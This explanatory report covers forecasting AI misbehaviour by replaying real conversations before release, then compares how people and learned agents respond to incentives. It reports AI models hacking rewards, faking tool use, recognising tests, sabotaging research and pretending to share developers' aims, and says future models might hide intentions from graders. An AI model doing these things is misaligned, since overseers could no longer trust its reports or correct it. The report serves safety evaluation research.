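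Challenging Prompts could not have measured calculator hacking, because those tests covered only forbidden content. The team later ran its audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so the audit would have warned OpenAI in time. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and one success in hindsight is little evidence of how often the audit would find rarer behaviours.

Conversations with older models can bring out new behaviour in a later one. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had GPT-5.1 answer messages that people sent to much older models in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 hacked at a similar rate in these replays and in its real conversations.

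OpenAI's announcement *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes calculator hacking as a form of reward hacking, which implies that the behaviour earned reward during training. But neither the announcement nor the paper identifies the reward or explains why it would have favoured fake searches, so they do not establish whether a faulty training reward was the cause.

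Several causes could explain this behaviour. The reward might have included a bonus for using the browser, or a grader might have treated any use of it as evidence of research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, lists what appears to be the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model was avoiding a rule about citing sources. Alternatively, the model may have learned the habit on tasks where using the browser made sense and carried it over to arithmetic.

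Replay can't distinguish between these causes, because it shows what the trained model does, not what training rewarded. Most old conversations have no reward attached, and the training graders may not work on them. As with a failure found in simulation, developers could check whether the reward was at fault by taking a task from training and using the reward to score two answers, one with a fake search and one that did the sum openly. If the two scored the same, developers could replay the same messages through saved copies of the model from different stages of training to see when the habit began and which tasks the model was learning from at the time.

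Finding the cause matters because the behaviour came back. It was more than three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, although the forecast was for a steep fall. In the system card, OpenAI had taken the early replay results as a sign that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. The researchers attribute most of the forecast error to the simulation, which suggests that a replay can miss a fault that depends on a tool if the simulated tool works differently from the real one.

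### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass the test and still misbehave after release. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". According to OpenAI, it has already influenced the results of tests of how closely models follow their developers' intentions.

Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being tested. They gave a separate copy of the model the complete record of an interaction and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also used one monitor to search the model's private reasoning (its chain of thought) for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another to search for any reasoning about how people or graders would oversee its work, which they call metagaming.

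| Sign of evaluation awareness | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning considers oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. The copy of the model mostly recognised ordinary tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A replayed conversation has few such cues, because a real person wrote the messages for a real purpose. Some of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

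These figures come from the easiest case, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own past conversations. In an actual pre-release test, the earlier answers come from an older model, and the new model might detect that they differ from what it would have written.

A realistic simulation also has to include errors and unexpected changes. A reply to a forum post of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that models often start to suspect they are being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. These problems also occur in real use, so a model may be less suspicious in a replay where every tool works than it would be after release.

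### Simulating the tools

Replay is harder for agents, because an agent's next action often depends on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original conversation. A coding task can involve hundreds of such actions. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would solve this problem, but the model could then do the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They worked with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, replaying sessions with GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave. When GPT-5.5 issued a command, the simulator had to produce a believable result. The researchers gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. If a command needed no outside resources, the simulator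 could run it on the copied code.

As a test of realism, another model had to pick the real ending to a session over a simulated one. Without the extra help, it chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of it, that rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing.

The result is promising, but GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so it may have missed mistakes in its simulations that a stronger model could detect. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the original sessions, which is more direct evidence that the simulation works. They also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but did not compare them with its behaviour once employees were using it.

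### Testing with public conversations

Only OpenAI has access to ChatGPT's private conversations, so outside auditors can't repeat the main experiment. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who used ChatGPT for free between 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share them. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

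Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast wrong by a factor of 2.44 would be either 24.4 or 4.1 in 100,000. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. That makes them useful for spotting large differences between models, but not accurate enough to settle close comparisons.

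Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, which makes some deception harder to detect. Without access to that reasoning, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. More than two thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages.

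### What replay misses

A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more conversations that are likely to cause trouble and correcting for this afterwards, as testers do when they simulate rare failures.

New kinds of misbehaviour need to occur several times before auditors are likely to notice them. The researchers who audited 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after the model's release assumed they would find anything that appeared at least ten times. Under that assumption, they could rule out only new misbehaviour that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 answers. On a service that gave 100 million answers a day, that rate would mean almost 2,900 cases daily.

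Comparing the forecast with real use can't expose every mistake either, because the same grader checks both sets of answers. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 answers are deceptive, but the grader catches only ten of them in both the replay and real use. The forecast will match the rate measured after release, but both will be ten times too low. Graders also rely on a model's reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, so a future model that kept its intentions out of its reasoning could go unnoticed in both checks.

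A replay covers only situations that have already arisen, and a more capable model may attract new uses. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long-running tasks had failed in ways its existing pre-release tests did not capture. The company discovered the failures during limited internal use, paused access and built new tests from them. Replaying old chats would probably not have helped much, because few of them gave a model the time or freedom to persist with a task for so long.

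People also change how they use a model once they get to know it. Williams and colleagues found that rates of most kinds of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing its instructions to the models during that time, so users did not cause all of the variation. The researchers recommend using the most recent conversations available. This should reduce the error, but those conversations cannot include reactions to a model that nobody has used.

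Replay covers only one answer at a time. If the new model gives a misleading answer, the old conversation does not show whether the user would challenge it, believe it or ask for something more dangerous. Early experiments that simulated several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were about how often single answers misbehave, not whether a user gradually comes to depend on the model over months.

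A limited trial with real users can show some of these reactions. Before releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI gave it to some users to compare it with other versions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model was deceptive in 1.6 per cent of this traffic, significantly less than GPT-5.1. The count included reward hacking, invented facts and false claims about tools. Such a trial exposes people to any faults the earlier tests missed, so it makes sense to run the replay first and keep the trial small.

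## How learned agents and human populations respond to incentives

A reward function rewards an agent for its actions, much as a bonus rewards a worker. Designers might hope to learn from how people responded to past bonuses and fines, or even to test a reward on people first. Governments might hope to do the reverse and test a new tax on simulated agents. How well either approach works depends on how similarly people and learned agents respond to incentives.

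### Teachers who changed the answers

In 1996 the Chicago public schools raised the stakes of a multiple-choice test. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and pupils in some grades needed a minimum score to advance to the next. Some teachers responded by changing wrong answers on their pupils' answer sheets.

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), searched for this in about 40,000 yearly class records from 1993 to 2000. One sign of cheating was a large rise in a class's scores that vanished the next year. They ranked each class's gain from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest) and calculated

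$$r_t^2+(1-r_{t+1})^2,$$

where $r_t$ is the rank this year and $r_{t+1}$ the rank of the same pupils a year later. A class that ranked 0.95 and then 0.10 scores 1.71 out of a possible 2. The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a weak class giving the same correct answers to the hardest questions.

In most classes, suspicious answers and unusual scores were nearly unrelated. But unusual scores were far more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers, and Jacob and Levitt counted the excess as cheating. They estimated that 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classes cheated on at least one of four tests each year. The true rate is probably higher, because when they altered six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method detected fewer than 60 per cent of these classes.

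A 2002 retest that teachers could not tamper with supported Jacob and Levitt's method for detecting cheating. Classes they had flagged for likely cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year on the original test, but only 12.6 points when measured by the retest. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns had gained 20.6 points on the original test and 21.1 on the retest.

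The 1996 reforms raised suspected cheating in weaker classes, where the threat was greatest, but had no significant effect in stronger ones. Before allowing for the reforms, a class had about a 1.1 per cent chance of being suspected of cheating on a given test. In classes one standard deviation below average, one of the two policies raised that chance by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65. (The text attributes the smaller figure to probation, but the coefficients in the table imply the opposite.) These effects are large for a mild incentive, since the district closed no elementary schools on probation during the period.

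The cheating also followed the scoring rule closely. Teachers were less likely to alter the answers of pupils whose results did not count. Cheating was 65 per cent less likely in classes with two grades, where a teacher would have had to falsify two different tests.

### A fine for late parents

Teachers did more of what they were paid for, but parents at day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, picked up their children late more often when they were fined for it. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups at ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being at least ten minutes late. Monthly fees were about $380. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

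| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centres that charged the fine. Ten centres is a small sample, but random assignment and the size of the change make chance an unlikely explanation.

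Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. The original contract gave a closing time but no penalty for lateness, so parents might have feared that a centre would eventually refuse to keep their child. The fine led them to think that a small charge was the worst that could happen, and they still thought so after the centres withdrew the fine. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, a replication project by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, instead says that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy, which displaced their earlier reasons for arriving on time.

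A much larger fine would probably have worked. But nobody could have predicted the result by treating the fine only as an added cost, because it also changed what parents believed about the arrangement.

### When a measure becomes a target

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. In Chicago, a high test score became weaker evidence of learning once schools' futures depended on it. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy describes the same breakdown, in which a proxy that correlates with the true objective under ordinary behaviour stops doing so when an agent optimises it.

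A measure can fail without any cheating. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) analysed workers who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In a simplified version of their model, a teacher puts effort $e_1$ into tested skills and $e_2$ into untested ones. The teacher receives a bonus $b$ for each unit of the first, and cares about both kinds of teaching to a degree $m$. The teacher chooses the efforts that maximise

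$$b\,e_1+m(e_1+e_2)-\tfrac12\left(e_1^2+e_2^2\right)-k\,e_1e_2.$$

The last two terms represent the burden of effort, and $k$ sets how much harder one task becomes when the teacher does more of the other. The table uses the invented values $m=3$ and $k=0.5$ and the assumption that pupils benefit in proportion to the product of the two efforts, because they need both.

| Bonus | Effort on tested skills | Effort on untested skills | Benefit to pupils |
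|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus for test scores helps, but a large one makes a teacher abandon everything the test doesn't cover. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a weak incentive or a fixed salary can be best when important work is hard to measure.

The model also shows why the remedy of weakening the incentive does not carry over easily to reward functions. When $m=0$, any positive bonus leads the teacher to put no effort into untested skills. An agent that learns only from a reward likewise has no reason to do things that the reward ignores. Dividing every reward by ten doesn't weaken the incentive, because the best policy stays the same. A penalty for straying from the agent's earlier behaviour comes closer to weakening it, because the penalty gives the agent a reason to keep doing things that the reward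 ignores.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas warned against using behaviour under old rules to predict behaviour under new ones, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. A forecast based on Chicago's records from before 1996 would have understated how often teachers cheated under the new policy. Importance weighting would not solve this problem, because it assumes that people respond to each treatment or rule as they did before.

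### Where people and learned agents differ

Teachers may care about their pupils, fear disgrace or think cheating is wrong, and a test-based policy has to overcome these motives before a teacher will forge an answer sheet. A language model also starts with habits, learned from human writing and earlier training, so $m$ is not zero for it. But each training update can directly change those habits along with the model's behaviour, whereas a bonus mostly changes what a person gains by acting on their motives, which stay much the same.

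Social norms restrain most people even when they would benefit from cheating. Even with the larger of the two increases added to the Chicago baseline, the rate of suspected cheating on any one test is below 2 per cent. Norms can also affect language models, but less reliably, as the mixed response to warnings in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* showed.

People and agents also search for exploits differently. The parents took three or four weeks to settle into their new habits, and each had at most one chance a day to be late. An agent in training can make thousands of attempts in that time. People need far fewer attempts, however, because they can understand a rule. A teacher doesn't have to stumble on the idea of changing an answer sheet. Language models can combine both advantages, since they can reason about a grader and try again many times. (Their success in attacking coding graders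 varied greatly with how much they could see.)

Variety among people limits the damage from a flawed incentive. Thousands of Chicago teachers decided separately whether to cheat, and one teacher's success did not automatically change another's behaviour. When a learned agent finds an exploit, training reinforces it in the single policy that produces all the agent's later attempts. If a developer releases the resulting model, every copy has the same tendency.

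The last difference makes agents easier to study than people. Gneezy and Rustichini could remove the fine but not the parents' experience of it. Removing a faulty reward does not undo what an agent has learned from it either. Beigi and colleagues' model soon went back to hacking when they restored the flawed reward. But developers can go back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the flawed reward and rerun the experiment with one change, which nobody can do with a city's teachers.

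### Does an agent want its reward?

A teacher who works for a bonus knows about the bonus and wants it. Alex Turner argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this is the wrong picture of a learned agent. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a run $\tau$ with return $G(\tau)$ changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau),$$

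where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the last factor is the direction that makes the run more likely. The return sets only the size of the change, and its sign if the return can be negative. Nothing in the formula requires the agent to represent reward or to aim for it.

If a delivery robot never scans a parcel twice during training, it never receives the high score for doing so, and training cannot reinforce the habit. A robot that had learned to rescan parcels would carry on after release without any reward, whereas a courier on commission might stop when the company stopped paying for scans.

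One reply is that the distinction matters little when testing a reward, because an agent that tries an exploit often enough in training learns it whether or not it wants reward in any meaningful sense. A stronger reply is that some models can reason about how people score them. Beigi and colleagues' model could recognise exploits before it used them regularly, and GPT-5.2 often reasoned about oversight on some tests. A model with a general habit of working out what a grader accepts could exploit a grader that wasn't used in its training.

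Turner's argument is convincing for simple agents, and it explains why an agent may not learn to exploit a loophole in its reward. It is less reassuring about a model that has learned to think about graders, because that habit can produce much of the same behavior as a desire for reward.

### When hacking spreads to other conduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether learning to hack changes a model in other ways. They taught a pretrained language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through extra documents or through its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments they knew could be hacked.

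The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for research into reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. The training had not directly rewarded any of these other behaviours.

Safety training on ordinary chat questions made the model behave well in chats, but much of its misconduct remained in tasks where it acted as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the model from exploiting the grader. When the model was told during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable, it still did so in nearly every attempt, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

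Permission seems to have changed what the model learned from cheating. Unpermitted cheating went against what the developers wanted, and the model may have learned to be the kind of system that works against them. Permission made cheating part of the task. The fine in Haifa is loosely similar because it also changed the meaning of an act, but it made lateness more common, while permission mainly stopped the hacking from spreading to other behaviour.

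The experiment shows that such spreading can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model the cheats and picked environments where they would work. The Chicago data show a pattern that looks similar: classes that cheated on three of the four tests were about 60 percentage points more likely to cheat on the fourth than classes that cheated on none of the three. This probably reflects teachers who were willing to cheat from the start, and Jacob and Levitt do not claim that cheating on one test made teachers more willing to cheat on another.

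### Learned agents as taxpayers

Learned agents might suit some economic problems better than historical records do. A government that wants to redistribute income has to predict how people will respond to a tax, and it can rarely experiment. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small simulated economy in which the taxpayers learn. Four agents collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some agents earn more per house than others. Each agent's reward rises with its after-tax income, but by less as it gets richer, and falls as it works more.

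A fifth learner, the planner, sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation shares the revenue equally. The planner's reward is equality multiplied by productivity (total income). The agents adapt to the taxes at the same time as the planner learns which rates increase its reward.

The planner's taxes scored 16 per cent higher on this measure than the next best system, based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no tax, they raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent.

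The agents also learned to avoid tax, which nobody had programmed them to do. Under the planner's rates and the Saez rates, they alternated between years of high and low income. To see how this can reduce tax, suppose the rate is 30 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 10 per cent on anything above. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 60 in total, while one that earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 40. The planner's taxes still gave better results, because the planner had learned its rates while the agents were learning to avoid them.

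Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) checked the method in a later *The AI Economist* paper, using a one-step economy where the Saez formula is known to be right. The planner learned nearly the same taxes. In the fuller economy with four agents, it beat the Saez taxes by 12 per cent on equality times productivity and by 8 per cent on average wellbeing weighted towards low earners. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6 and 2 per cent.

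This version also illustrates how records can mislead. The Saez formula sets the tax rate at a given income as

$$\tau=\frac{1-G}{1-G+\alpha e},$$

where $G$ is the value society places on extra money for people above that income, $\alpha$ describes how incomes are distributed there, and $e$ is the elasticity. Elasticity is the percentage by which income rises when the share that people keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. A standard analysis of the simulated tax records gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula produced the best results with a value of about 3. If $G$ is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 1.5, for example, the first value gives a tax rate of 31 per cent and the second gives 12.

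Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trade between the agents. When the tax on high incomes rose, the best builder bought fewer materials. The price of materials fell, and the poorer agents who gathered them earned less, although the higher rate did not apply to these agents. The usual calculation leaves out this effect because it treats each taxpayer's response as independent.

Zheng and colleagues claim their method avoids the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to each new tax, but the agents can adapt only in ways the simulation allows. They can work less or move income between years, but they cannot hide income, emigrate or vote for another government. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point and adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on how the planner measures welfare. Equality times productivity is itself a proxy reward, since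 it gives no weight to how hard people have to work.

### Testing the taxes on people

For the 2020 paper, the researchers also tested the taxes on people recruited online in the United States. Groups of four played a five-minute version of the game under each of four tax systems, in random order, and earned bonuses that depended on their income and work in the game. Participants were paid an average of $11.26 for about half an hour.

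On equality times productivity, the planner's tax did about as well as the Saez tax and significantly better than no tax. In a second batch of games, it beat all three alternatives on a measure that gave more weight to the poorest players. These results are encouraging, given that the designers developed the tax without any data on people.

The 16 per cent advantage over Saez did not reappear with human players, but the experiment was not a clean test of it. The researchers used one fixed set of rates, chosen from the planner's better results, rather than the full system, which reset taxes every year. They removed trading because people found the controls too difficult, made movement free, and cut the income brackets to a third of their size because people produced less. They also discarded 14 of 125 games in which total income was very low, mainly because of connection problems and inactive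 players. Doing so may have removed some games in which the players themselves had wrecked the economy.

People blocked each other's access to wood and stone and trapped rivals in corners, which the learned agents did not do. The agents had little reason to, because they could profit from trade, which the human version did not allow. Retraining the agents without trade would have shown how much of the blocking came from the changed rules and how much from human nature.

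### Simple programs that learn to keep prices high

The tax experiment uses learned agents to represent people, but in online markets the actual population can consist of learning programs. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when competing firms let such programs set their prices. Two Q-learning programs repeatedly chose among 15 prices. Each stored only the last pair of prices, and its reward was its own firm's profit. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

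The researchers measured the result by the profit gain,

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ is the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi^M$ is the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. Across a wide range of settings for the learning programs, the average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent.

Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price to test whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn how to compete. The other program cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level. The threat of this punishment made undercutting unprofitable.

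A simplified example shows why the threat of retaliation deters only programs that give enough weight to future profits. Suppose each firm earns 18 a round while prices are high. A firm that undercuts earns 25 once, and then both firms earn 10 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, keeping prices high is worth 360 and undercutting is worth 215. With a factor of 0.35, keeping prices high is worth 27.7 and undercutting is worth 30.4, so undercutting pays. In the experiment, the profit gain likewise fell from more than 80 per cent to 16 per cent when the researchers lowered the factor to 0.35.

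The reward served each firm well, but it left out customers, who were harmed. That harm arose only because two learners adapted to each other. A test agent trained against a rival with fixed prices could not have learned to use the rival's reactions to sustain high prices, because the rival would not have reacted. Designers whose agents will meet other learning agents therefore need to train several agents together.

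It is less clear that this would happen in a real market. In a typical setting, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or eight years if prices change every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, a critical reply, argues that Q-learning reaches such outcomes too slowly to matter to a firm, and only when competitors commit to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues answer part of this objection by noting that profits began to rise long before the programs settled, and that firms could train them in advance.

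When the researchers paired each program trained in advance with a new rival, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered to nearly its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The programs had mostly learned to coordinate with a particular rival, but they had also learned something that helped them coordinate with a new one more quickly.

### Do language models respond as people do?

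Language models learn from human writing, so they might imitate human responses to incentives better than agents that learn from scratch. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every case, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. However, most of the tests resembled experiments in its training data, and the Lucas critique fully applies to predictions about a rule that people have never lived under.

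Predicting a particular person is harder. Peng and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving language models detailed information about real people, then compared the twins' answers with those people's answers in 19 studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2.

When models perform tasks themselves instead of imitating people, they seem to respond to difficulty somewhat as humans do. Chicago teachers cheated more in weak classes, where honest teaching was least likely to produce the required score. In two experiments from 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* and *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, most models exploited loopholes more often, or at least no less often, when the honest task was harder. The similarity may be shallow, because a teacher who cheats weighs the chance of getting caught, while a model in these tests loses nothing by trying.

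### Using people to test a reward, and agents to test a policy

If either people or learned agents can exploit a reward, the other group usually can too, but how often one group does so doesn't predict how often the other will. Before training a delivery robot with a reward for each scan, a company could test that reward by paying its human couriers a bonus per scan. If even one courier scans the same parcel repeatedly, the company has found a fault in the reward, even if the other couriers are honest.

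If no courier exploits the rule in a trial, the company has learned little. If couriers exploited it as rarely as Chicago classes cheated on a single test, at 1.1 per cent, a trial with 50 couriers would have only a 42 per cent chance of including anyone who did. The company would do better to ask the couriers to cheat and pay them for each method they find, because this removes the norms against cheating, which the robot won't have. Even then, people will overlook exploits that depend on thousands of attempts or on actions that a person would find too tedious.

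People can also help identify what the reward leaves out. A courier can say that customers hate finding parcels in the rain, a harm that will appear in a simulation only if someone has included it.

Learned agents can also look for loopholes in a policy before people do. Anyone able to move income between years would save tax under the same rates as the agents, so a government could respond by taxing average income over several years and running the simulation again. But the simulation could not show how many people would bother, or whether they would come to see avoidance as normal once their neighbours did it. Finding out would require a trial with people, ideally a small, randomised one like the fine in Haifa, though even that may have lasting effects on its participants.

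Simulation is most informative when the policy will govern software. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market, which they could not do with a human manager. The simulation would also need the rivals' programs, since a program that keeps prices high alongside one rival's program may at first compete with another's.
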